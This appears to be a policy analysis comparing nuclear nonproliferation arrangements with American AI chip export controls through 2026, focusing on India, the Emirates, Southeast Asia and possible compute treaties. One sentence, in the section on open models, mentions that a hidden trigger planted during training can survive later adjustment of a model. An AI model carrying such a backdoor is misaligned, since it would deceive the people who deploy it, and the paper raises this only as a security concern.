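In 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership under which Australia, a non-nuclear-weapon state, is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. The NPT requires safeguards on nuclear material in peaceful activities. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement therefore lets a state, under an arrangement with the agency, withdraw material from normal safeguards for military uses other than weapons, such as submarine propulsion. No state has yet used this provision.

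Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and it will receive the submarine reactors as sealed units. China objects that the transfer would still put bomb material beyond ordinary inspection. Unlike India's waiver, this exception is open in principle to every member, but in practice a state needs either a submarine reactor of its own, which Brazil is developing, or a nuclear power willing to help. President Trump approved South Korean plans for nuclear-powered submarines in 2025, so Australia may soon not be the only state to use the exception.

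### American chip licences since May 2025

Chip exporters have no equivalent of the NSG. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers goods with military uses, works by consensus like the NSG, and Russia, a member, has blocked most new controls since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and its partners therefore act through national rules. *India's Quest for Advanced Technology in the Era of Export Controls* (Bhandari, 2023) pointed out that Japan and the Netherlands had followed American controls without naming China as the target. Their officials could refuse a licence for any destination, including India.

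Washington stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but the rule's text remained in the regulations for eighteen months. It still required a licence to export the most advanced chips almost anywhere. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) explains that officials enforced this requirement only for certain listed countries and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed state. Exporters to everyone else relied on a press release and later guidance.

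#### Sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. Officials would consider applications case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and a set memory speed, where they had previously presumed refusal. Among the conditions:

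- total shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of those to customers in the United States;
- the sales could not delay American orders;
- an independent American laboratory had to test each shipment;
- the buyer had to screen the customers who would use the chips remotely.

If Nvidia had shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers, it could therefore have sought permission to send 100,000 to China. The Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed India half that many equally fast chips over three years. The January rule also kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

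#### The deal with the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates got access to American AI chips through a bargain with the United States government. The two countries signed an AI framework in May 2025, and on 10 July 2026 Washington moved the Emirates into a favoured export category. The Federal Register notice cites military cooperation, including during the American campaign against Iran, and Emirati controls on sensitive trade. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* adds that the chip approvals depend on the Emirates making matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

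Even so, the Emirates as a whole did not gain unrestricted access. Washington approved buyers by name: government agencies, eight American technology companies and two Emirati ones, G42 and Core42. To keep their status, the two Emirati companies must become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Other buyers need licences, though officials presume approval. A nuclear supplier might ask a buyer to accept inspectors or return used fuel, but it does not normally require the buyer's power company to become a company of the supplier's country.

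#### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 a new rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and added licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries that now need licences for advanced chips. American-owned buyers in the five newly listed countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. A Singaporean university therefore needs a licence to buy chips that an American cloud company in Singapore can buy without one.

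The rule also requires a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to Chinese-owned companies. That is only about 760 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each. Data centres already above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The position in early December 2026 was roughly as follows.

| Destination | Licence for advanced chips | How officials treat buyers |
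|---|---|---|
| India, Japan and most of Europe | Not normally | Free to buy, unless the data centre serves Chinese-owned companies above the limit |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, except for American-owned buyers | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for named buyers | Presumption of approval |
| China | Yes | Case by case up to about the H200, presumption of refusal above it |
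| Russia, Iran and other arms-embargoed states | Yes | Presumption of refusal |

Washington had some evidence for its choice of countries. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk, citing the White House, says that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. He also notes that Singapore accounted for nearly 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but this is weaker evidence because Nvidia has said that many customers are invoiced through Singapore for chips that go elsewhere. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports the Singapore government's reply that it does not condone companies using the country to evade other countries' laws.

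Officials will consider how well a country's export controls work and how closely it cooperates on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. The five countries can therefore improve their chances, but nobody has told them by how much, and the rule sets no score or deadline after which a country leaves the list.

### Pax Silica

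Pax Silica, a group that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains from minerals to data centres, is the closest thing to a suppliers' club for chips. *India Joins Pax Silica*, published by India's World, lists the founding signatories as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel, Britain, Greece, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which are both essential to making the best chips, attended but did not sign.

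India was not a founder of Pax Silica but joined on 20 February 2026 at an AI summit in New Delhi. It signed the group's declaration and, according to PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative*, a bilateral addendum called the India–U.S. AI Opportunity Partnership. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes the ceremony as a sign that India and the US were repairing relations after a turbulent year.

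Joining Pax Silica does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore was a founding signatory, and eleven months later Washington put it on the new licence list. The Emirates' privileges come from a separate rule specific to them, and their companies still need approval by name. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) finds that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" designers under the November rule and need individual approval. India can buy freely because it has been in a favoured American export category since 2018, before Pax Silica existed. Fedasiuk says that, as India considers becoming a global computing hub, it will be important for the United States to stop restricted Chinese companies from training models on chips there.

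India's position nonetheless differs from the nuclear case. The NSG still excludes India, while a group set up to organise the AI supply chain admitted it within ten weeks of forming. Tellis complained in 2023 that American officials were still refusing India advanced computing equipment because of remote links to its nuclear weapons programme. Countries without nuclear weapons, such as Brazil and Malaysia, now need licences that India does not.

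### Consensus, discretion and a buyer's trust

India waited more than three years for its nuclear waiver and has now kept it for eighteen. The suppliers cannot cancel it without the consent of Russia and France, which both want to sell India reactors. The same veto power that keeps India out of the group therefore also protects its waiver. An Indian power company planning a plant that will run for sixty years can have some confidence that the common rules will not change in that time. It cannot be sure of any one supplier, since each remains free to stop selling, and American law provides for ending cooperation if India tests another bomb.

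The United States can grant or restrict access to chips faster than a supplier group can. The Emirates went from signing a framework to favoured status in fourteen months. Singapore's companies learned of their new licence requirement three days before it took effect, and the government invited comments afterwards. Officials can respond to smuggling without persuading 47 other governments, but the speed also makes investment riskier. An adviser quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* expects delays of months for new projects with Chinese links, and says lenders wait when a borrower cannot say when the chips will arrive.

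Buyers can adapt to a strict rule more easily than to one whose meaning changes. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the November rule a significant policy shift from earlier US government advice that merely providing computing capacity was not an export. According to Holland & Knight, officials also announced that an older restriction had always covered some purchases and remote use on behalf of Chinese companies, and that companies that had violated it should report themselves. A data centre owner who had followed legal advice could now face an investigation.

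Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), written before the November rule, called American policy "inconsistent and mercurial". It advised middle powers to be careful about depending on AI systems they do not control, and linked the growth of national AI projects to concern about this dependence. Those projects also need chips, mostly American ones, so for now they reduce a country's dependence on foreign cloud companies more than its dependence on the US government.

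A chip suppliers' group with a consensus rule would give buyers more stability once they were admitted. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would each gain a veto over changes to the common rules, and some of them would use it to protect sales. The United States could still refuse to sell its own products, as any nuclear supplier can. But its present controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology, and its partners would probably want a say over those controls before joining.

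## Which resentments would carry over to a compute regime

The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months and its caps never took effect, but it gave the countries in its middle group a specific policy to object to. Indian reactions are the best evidence so far of which nuclear grievances a compute regime would revive, because India is the NPT's most persistent critic and the rule would have capped Indian chip imports.

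### How Indians reacted to the country tiers

Raj Shekhar, who leads responsible AI work at India's software industry association, called the rule "disproportionate and ill-advised" in an early 2025 article for the research organisation ORF America. He found the earlier American controls on China understandable, and would also have accepted controls on countries that helped China get around them, if Washington had evidence. But this rule restricted about 150 countries, including India, a member of the Quad, a security partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia.

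*In the face of Washington's tech shenanigans, New Delhi should choose collaboration*, published in India's World, concluded that India could not rely on the United States alone, because it would put its own technological lead ahead of its partners' needs. After the repeal, the magazine Swarajya warned that the rule had still set a precedent for restricting countries that are not among Washington's closest allies.

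Some Indians were less worried. In January 2025 an article in Business Standard pointed out that the limits were large compared with what Indian data centres were using. It treated 100,000 chips a year as the limit for all Indian companies combined, but each approved company could apply for about that many, so the limits were even looser. The article also took American fears of leakage seriously. A company in India had reportedly bought 1,100 Nvidia chips from Malaysia and resold them to Russia for $300 million. (At over $270,000 each, they were probably servers containing several chips.) The article argued that more Indian companies would win American approval if the Indian authorities stopped such sales.

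India's complaint about the NPT was much broader than Shekhar's. Trivedi and Rajiv Gandhi wanted the nuclear powers to limit themselves, whereas Shekhar wanted Washington to treat India as the partner it already was. He listed what the United States could ask for in return for chips, including cooperation on AI safety, data for research and duty-free entry for American AI products.

### Official statements and nuclear comparisons

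The Indian government has been more diplomatic than the commentators. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth global AI summit and the first in the Global South. The summit's declaration, printed in Mint's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by 88 nations, global organisations* (2026), stresses affordable access to AI resources for all countries and takes note of a "voluntary and non-binding" charter on spreading them. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that the world had accepted Prime Minister Modi's vision of democratising these resources, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026). At the G7 summit in June, Modi said the use of technology must rest on "inclusivity, security and public good", according to IANS's *G7 Summit* (2026).

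These statements call for sharing AI without accusing anyone of withholding it. The United States, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed the declaration, which was easier because it imposed no obligations.

Developing countries have collectively used sharper language. The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing states, rejected technological monopolies that hold its members back at its 2023 summit in Havana. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with over 140 sponsors, that called for a non-discriminatory business environment in AI. Both texts predate the Diffusion Rule and concern fair trade and development. UN Secretary-General António Guterres came closer to describing a hierarchy in December 2024, when he told the Security Council that a world of AI "haves and have-nots" would be perpetually unstable.

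Explicit comparisons with the NPT come mostly from researchers. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, Stauffacher (2026) warns that most countries will reject binding rules if the leading states seem to be "pulling up the ladder". He adds that many people in the Global South think the nuclear powers never fully met their commitments under Article IV. Arindam Goswami, in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, a study for the Takshashila Institution, uses India's nuclear history to predict how countries will respond to chip controls. But another Takshashila paper, *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, rejects the nuclear comparison. It argues that even a model with alarming abilities does not change the balance of national power for long, because other companies soon match it, and that India should treat AI as a vital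 general-purpose technology.

There is thus little sign that anger at the NPT has already carried over to chips. Any forecast that it will must rest mainly on whether the causes of the four nuclear complaints are also present for chips.

### The four complaints compared

| Complaint | Under today's chip controls | Under a compute treaty | Compared with the nuclear case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal status | Present, but the lists change | Depends on whether the leaders obey the same limits | Weaker while countries can move up |
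| Unequal duties | Present | Likely, unless the leaders also accept inspection | Probably stronger |
| Unkept promises | Mostly absent, since the leaders have promised little | Likely if access falls short | Weaker at first, possibly stronger later |
| Selective application | Present and well documented | Depends on who grants exceptions | Stronger |

#### Unequal status

India can never qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under Article IX of the NPT, whereas the United States can change its chip list in weeks. India faced a cap in January 2025 and can buy chips freely today. Governments will find a low rank easier to bear if they can hope to leave it, so this complaint should be weaker for compute as long as the list keeps changing.

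Excluded countries may resent having no vote more. Kumari (2026) warned in *AI slow down* that countries outside the contest between Washington and Beijing could lose influence over the rules for AI. Vashistha (2026) complained in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how the technology is built, tested and governed. Neither was writing about chip tiers, but their concerns would apply directly to a treaty council consisting only of the United States and China. Such a treaty would be less equal in this respect than the NPT, whose review conferences work by consensus and let any member object.

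Stauffacher's remedy is to limit binding rules to the most extreme risks and base them on what a system can do, regardless of who built it. The rules would apply to models that took at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP to train and had shown abilities well beyond earlier ones. American and Chinese companies would reach these thresholds first, so India would have no complaint about unequal status at the start. It might have one later if the regime let the leaders keep models that it forbade latecomers to build.

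#### Unequal duties

Inspection under the Diffusion Rule ran in only one direction. Shekhar did not ask for inspections of American data centres, and Indian objections were mainly about access. That focus could change if a treaty sent inspectors into Indian facilities. West German companies feared that nuclear inspectors would steal industrial secrets, and a data centre holds more information of value to a competitor than most reactors do, including its customers' data.

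It would be easy to overstate how much anyone has said about this so far.

The forecast that this complaint will grow is based on the West German parallel and commercial logic, and almost no statements support it yet.

#### Unkept promises

The leading compute states have made few firm promises that they could break. But memories of the NPT could damage a compute treaty before it starts. Stauffacher thinks states will believe an offer of access only if it is real, funded and early.

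The earlier condition for staying in a regime can show why belief matters. In that invented example, shared AI access was worth 15 units a year, and the state stayed by a margin of 4. Suppose it now expects to receive only a fraction q of what the leaders promised. It stays if

1 + 15q + 6 ≥ 18,

which requires q to be at least 11/15, or about 73 percent. A government that expected the leaders to deliver half of the promised access would refuse, even if they intended to deliver all of it. Access has one advantage over disarmament here, because states can check within months whether chips or model services have arrived. Early delivery could therefore repair trust quickly, and an early shortfall would be just as visible.

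#### Selective application

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, in which they called the protection of AI supply chains a "shared endeavour". Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) lists Singapore among them. The next day, Singapore's companies learned that they would need licences for advanced American chips, while India, which also signed the declaration, needs none.

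The Takshashila Institution complained earlier in 2026 that India gains nothing if chip access depends on "the policy mood of the US administration". This complaint has the best evidence, and it should be stronger than in the nuclear case because American chip rules have changed far more often than the nuclear suppliers' rules. But each decision may do less lasting damage, because Washington can reverse it just as fast.

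The countries with the most reason to complain may also be different. The Pakistani think tank CISS calls India's nuclear exception a double standard, and adds that Washington sanctioned Turkey but not India for buying the same Russian air defence system. India is again favoured for now. Indonesia, which spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement at the 2026 review conference, and Brazil, which has long resisted wider nuclear inspections, are on the new licence list.

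### What would sharpen the resentment

Japan and Germany grew rich without nuclear weapons, but it is less clear that a country could do so without advanced AI. Stauffacher warns that AI will first automate call centres, transcription and junior software work, service exports through which many poor countries hoped to develop. India could lose such work, but the Takshashila Institution expects Indian software companies to do well by fitting AI into other firms' operations. For that, they need reliable access to models and chips. The restrictions that followed India's 1974 nuclear test brought heavy costs and long delays to its nuclear programme, while restrictions on AI could threaten one of its largest export industries.

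Dependence on foreign data centres also carries a physical risk. Stauffacher reports that strikes on large data centres in the Gulf during the fighting of June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the war. A regime that told countries to rent computing power abroad would have to address the fear of such disruption.

The United States has imposed its chip rules without a treaty. India could say that it had no obligations under the NPT because it had never signed it, but an Indonesian buyer needs an American licence whether or not Indonesia agrees with the policy. Countries have a stronger complaint when they never consented to the rules, although without a treaty they also have not permanently given anything up.

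Private companies would benefit from a compute hierarchy much more directly than they did from the nuclear one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies used the idea of a race with China to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. For instance, the day after attending President Trump's inauguration, the head of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War". A restricted country could easily suspect that a rule presented as a safety measure was protecting American sales. It would be wrong to treat the controls as a corporate scheme, however, because the industry is divided and Nvidia wants to sell China more chips. Transformer's evidence also concerns lobbying in Washington, so it doesn't show how common this suspicion is abroad.

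The most serious difference from the nuclear case may be that governments disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. The Non-Aligned Movement wants fewer nuclear weapons and no new nuclear powers, so its members share the treaty's aim even when they attack its terms. Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026) observes that the summit kept safety on its agenda but gave priority to who gets to participate in AI. A government that doubts the danger will see a training limit as a loss with no benefit in return. The AI incidents of 2026 could narrow this disagreement, and Kumari cites two of them as reasons for stronger testing.

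### What would soften it

Openly released models are the main reason restricted countries have not complained more. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* says that users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and that Chinese open models are becoming the standard basis for national AI projects in the Global South. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one developer may download many versions, but the scale is still large.

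The Takshashila Institution argues that India gains from these models whether Chinese companies train them on American or Chinese chips. It wants India to combine them with American and home-grown models so that no supplier has too much power over the country. The institution would exclude Chinese models from defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, because a hidden trigger planted in training can survive later adjustment. Running a downloaded model also requires chips, and India will not buy Huawei's for security reasons. Rival suppliers therefore give India much more choice of models than of chips.

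Access to chips can also grow. The Diffusion Rule's allowance for approved companies would have more than tripled by 2027, whereas the NPT would never have permitted India any nuclear weapons. Absolute growth may satisfy a government that wants better hospitals, even if it does little for one that wants to catch up with the United States.

These factors would soften resentment less as a regime became stricter. Leaders trying to contain a dangerous capability would want to stop the release of open models that had it, bring rival suppliers into the agreement and tighten limits as training methods improved. The Takshashila Institution already advises India to resist joining any coalition that restricts open models. The fairly mild reactions to American chip controls are therefore a poor guide to how countries would react to a treaty that closed these gaps.

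### What earlier denials did to their targets

Goswami finds that withholding technology works when several supplier countries act together and control the supply chain, and when the target has neither the skills to build a substitute nor another partner to turn to.

| Case | Suppliers' control | Suppliers' cooperation | Result, according to Goswami |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's nuclear programme after 1974 | High | High | India mastered the whole fuel cycle after decades, at great cost |
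| India's space programme | High | High | Near independence in two decades, with some Russian help |
| Supercomputers for India, 1990s | High | Low | India built its own machines and found other partners |
| Biotechnology | Low | High | Suppliers could not close all the gaps |
| Strong encryption, 1990s | Low | Low | Controls failed |
| Iraq's nuclear programme, 1980s | High | High | Denial succeeded, with military force |

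Some of these verdicts are too simple. Inspectors found in 1991 that Iraq had come close to a bomb despite the controls, so war and inspections deserve more of the credit for stopping it. Goswami writes that Russia was outside the suppliers' group when it helped India's nuclear programme, but the Soviet Union was a founding member of the group. Three of the six cases concern India, which had far more scientists and money than most countries that a compute regime would restrict.

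Even India's successes were uneven. Its space agency now sells cheap satellite launches to the world. In computing, Goswami credits the national mission that began in 2015 with 37 supercomputers and a combined speed of about 40 petaflops, roughly half of it from Indian content. About 600 Nvidia H100 chips could match that speed in the high-precision arithmetic that supercomputer rankings use. Goswami concedes that India has a long way to go.

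Goswami expects controls on AI to work less well than controls on chips, because algorithms and software spread easily. For chips, he predicts that China will suffer for three to five years but have hardware good enough for most civilian uses by 2030. Huawei's small output in 2026 suggests this forecast may be optimistic, but the quality of Chinese models supports his view that denying chips does not reliably deny capability.

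### How excluded states might respond

**Bargaining for an exception** is the response with the most evidence behind it. India negotiated for three years to get its nuclear waiver, and has since joined Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration. The Emirates exchanged investment and security cooperation for chips. Shekhar's list of possible concessions fits this approach. Bargaining works best for countries that have something Washington wants, and each success leaves the other countries with one fewer capable critic. India's campaign against the NPT softened after it obtained nuclear trade, and a similar bargain over chips would probably make it less willing to speak for Indonesia or Kenya. The Takshashila Institution warns that India still has no guaranteed volume or price, so its exception is less secure than the nuclear one.

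**Home-grown programmes** are already under way, though most are less independent than the name suggests. In March 2026 the Indian company Sarvam released a model with 105 billion parameters, trained from scratch on computers in India for the country's ten most widely spoken languages. India does not yet make advanced chips on a commercial scale, so the project reduced India's dependence on foreign models more than on foreign hardware. The Takshashila Institution recommends full national control only for a few sensitive uses, and public funding for software that would let developers switch easily from Nvidia's chips to others. Few developing countries could follow even this limited plan alone. Stauffacher suggests they pool their money for regional computing centres, as European states did for physics research at CERN.

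Refusing to join a compute treaty would protect a country less than refusing to join the NPT protected India in 1968. India kept its right to build a bomb with its own engineers and uranium. A country outside a compute treaty would keep the right to train large models but might have no chips to do it with, especially if members refused to sell to outsiders. Refusal would be realistic for a country that China was willing to supply, but only if China had chips to spare and stayed outside the treaty itself. This is an inference from how the chip market works, since no compute treaty exists.

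**A counter-treaty** has the weakest support. The states behind the 2017 nuclear ban had waited almost fifty years for disarmament before they wrote their own rules, and they agreed on what they wanted to abolish. Developing countries want more AI, so an AI counterpart would more likely guarantee access than prohibit large models. Stauffacher cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belong to none of the major international AI governance initiatives, which gives them a reason to prefer their own forum. The New Delhi Declaration could supply some of the language, but its signatories made no binding commitments. Goswami notes that India made little use of alliances with other restricted countries when suppliers denied it space technology. India now has less reason to lead those countries because it has better access to chips than many of them.
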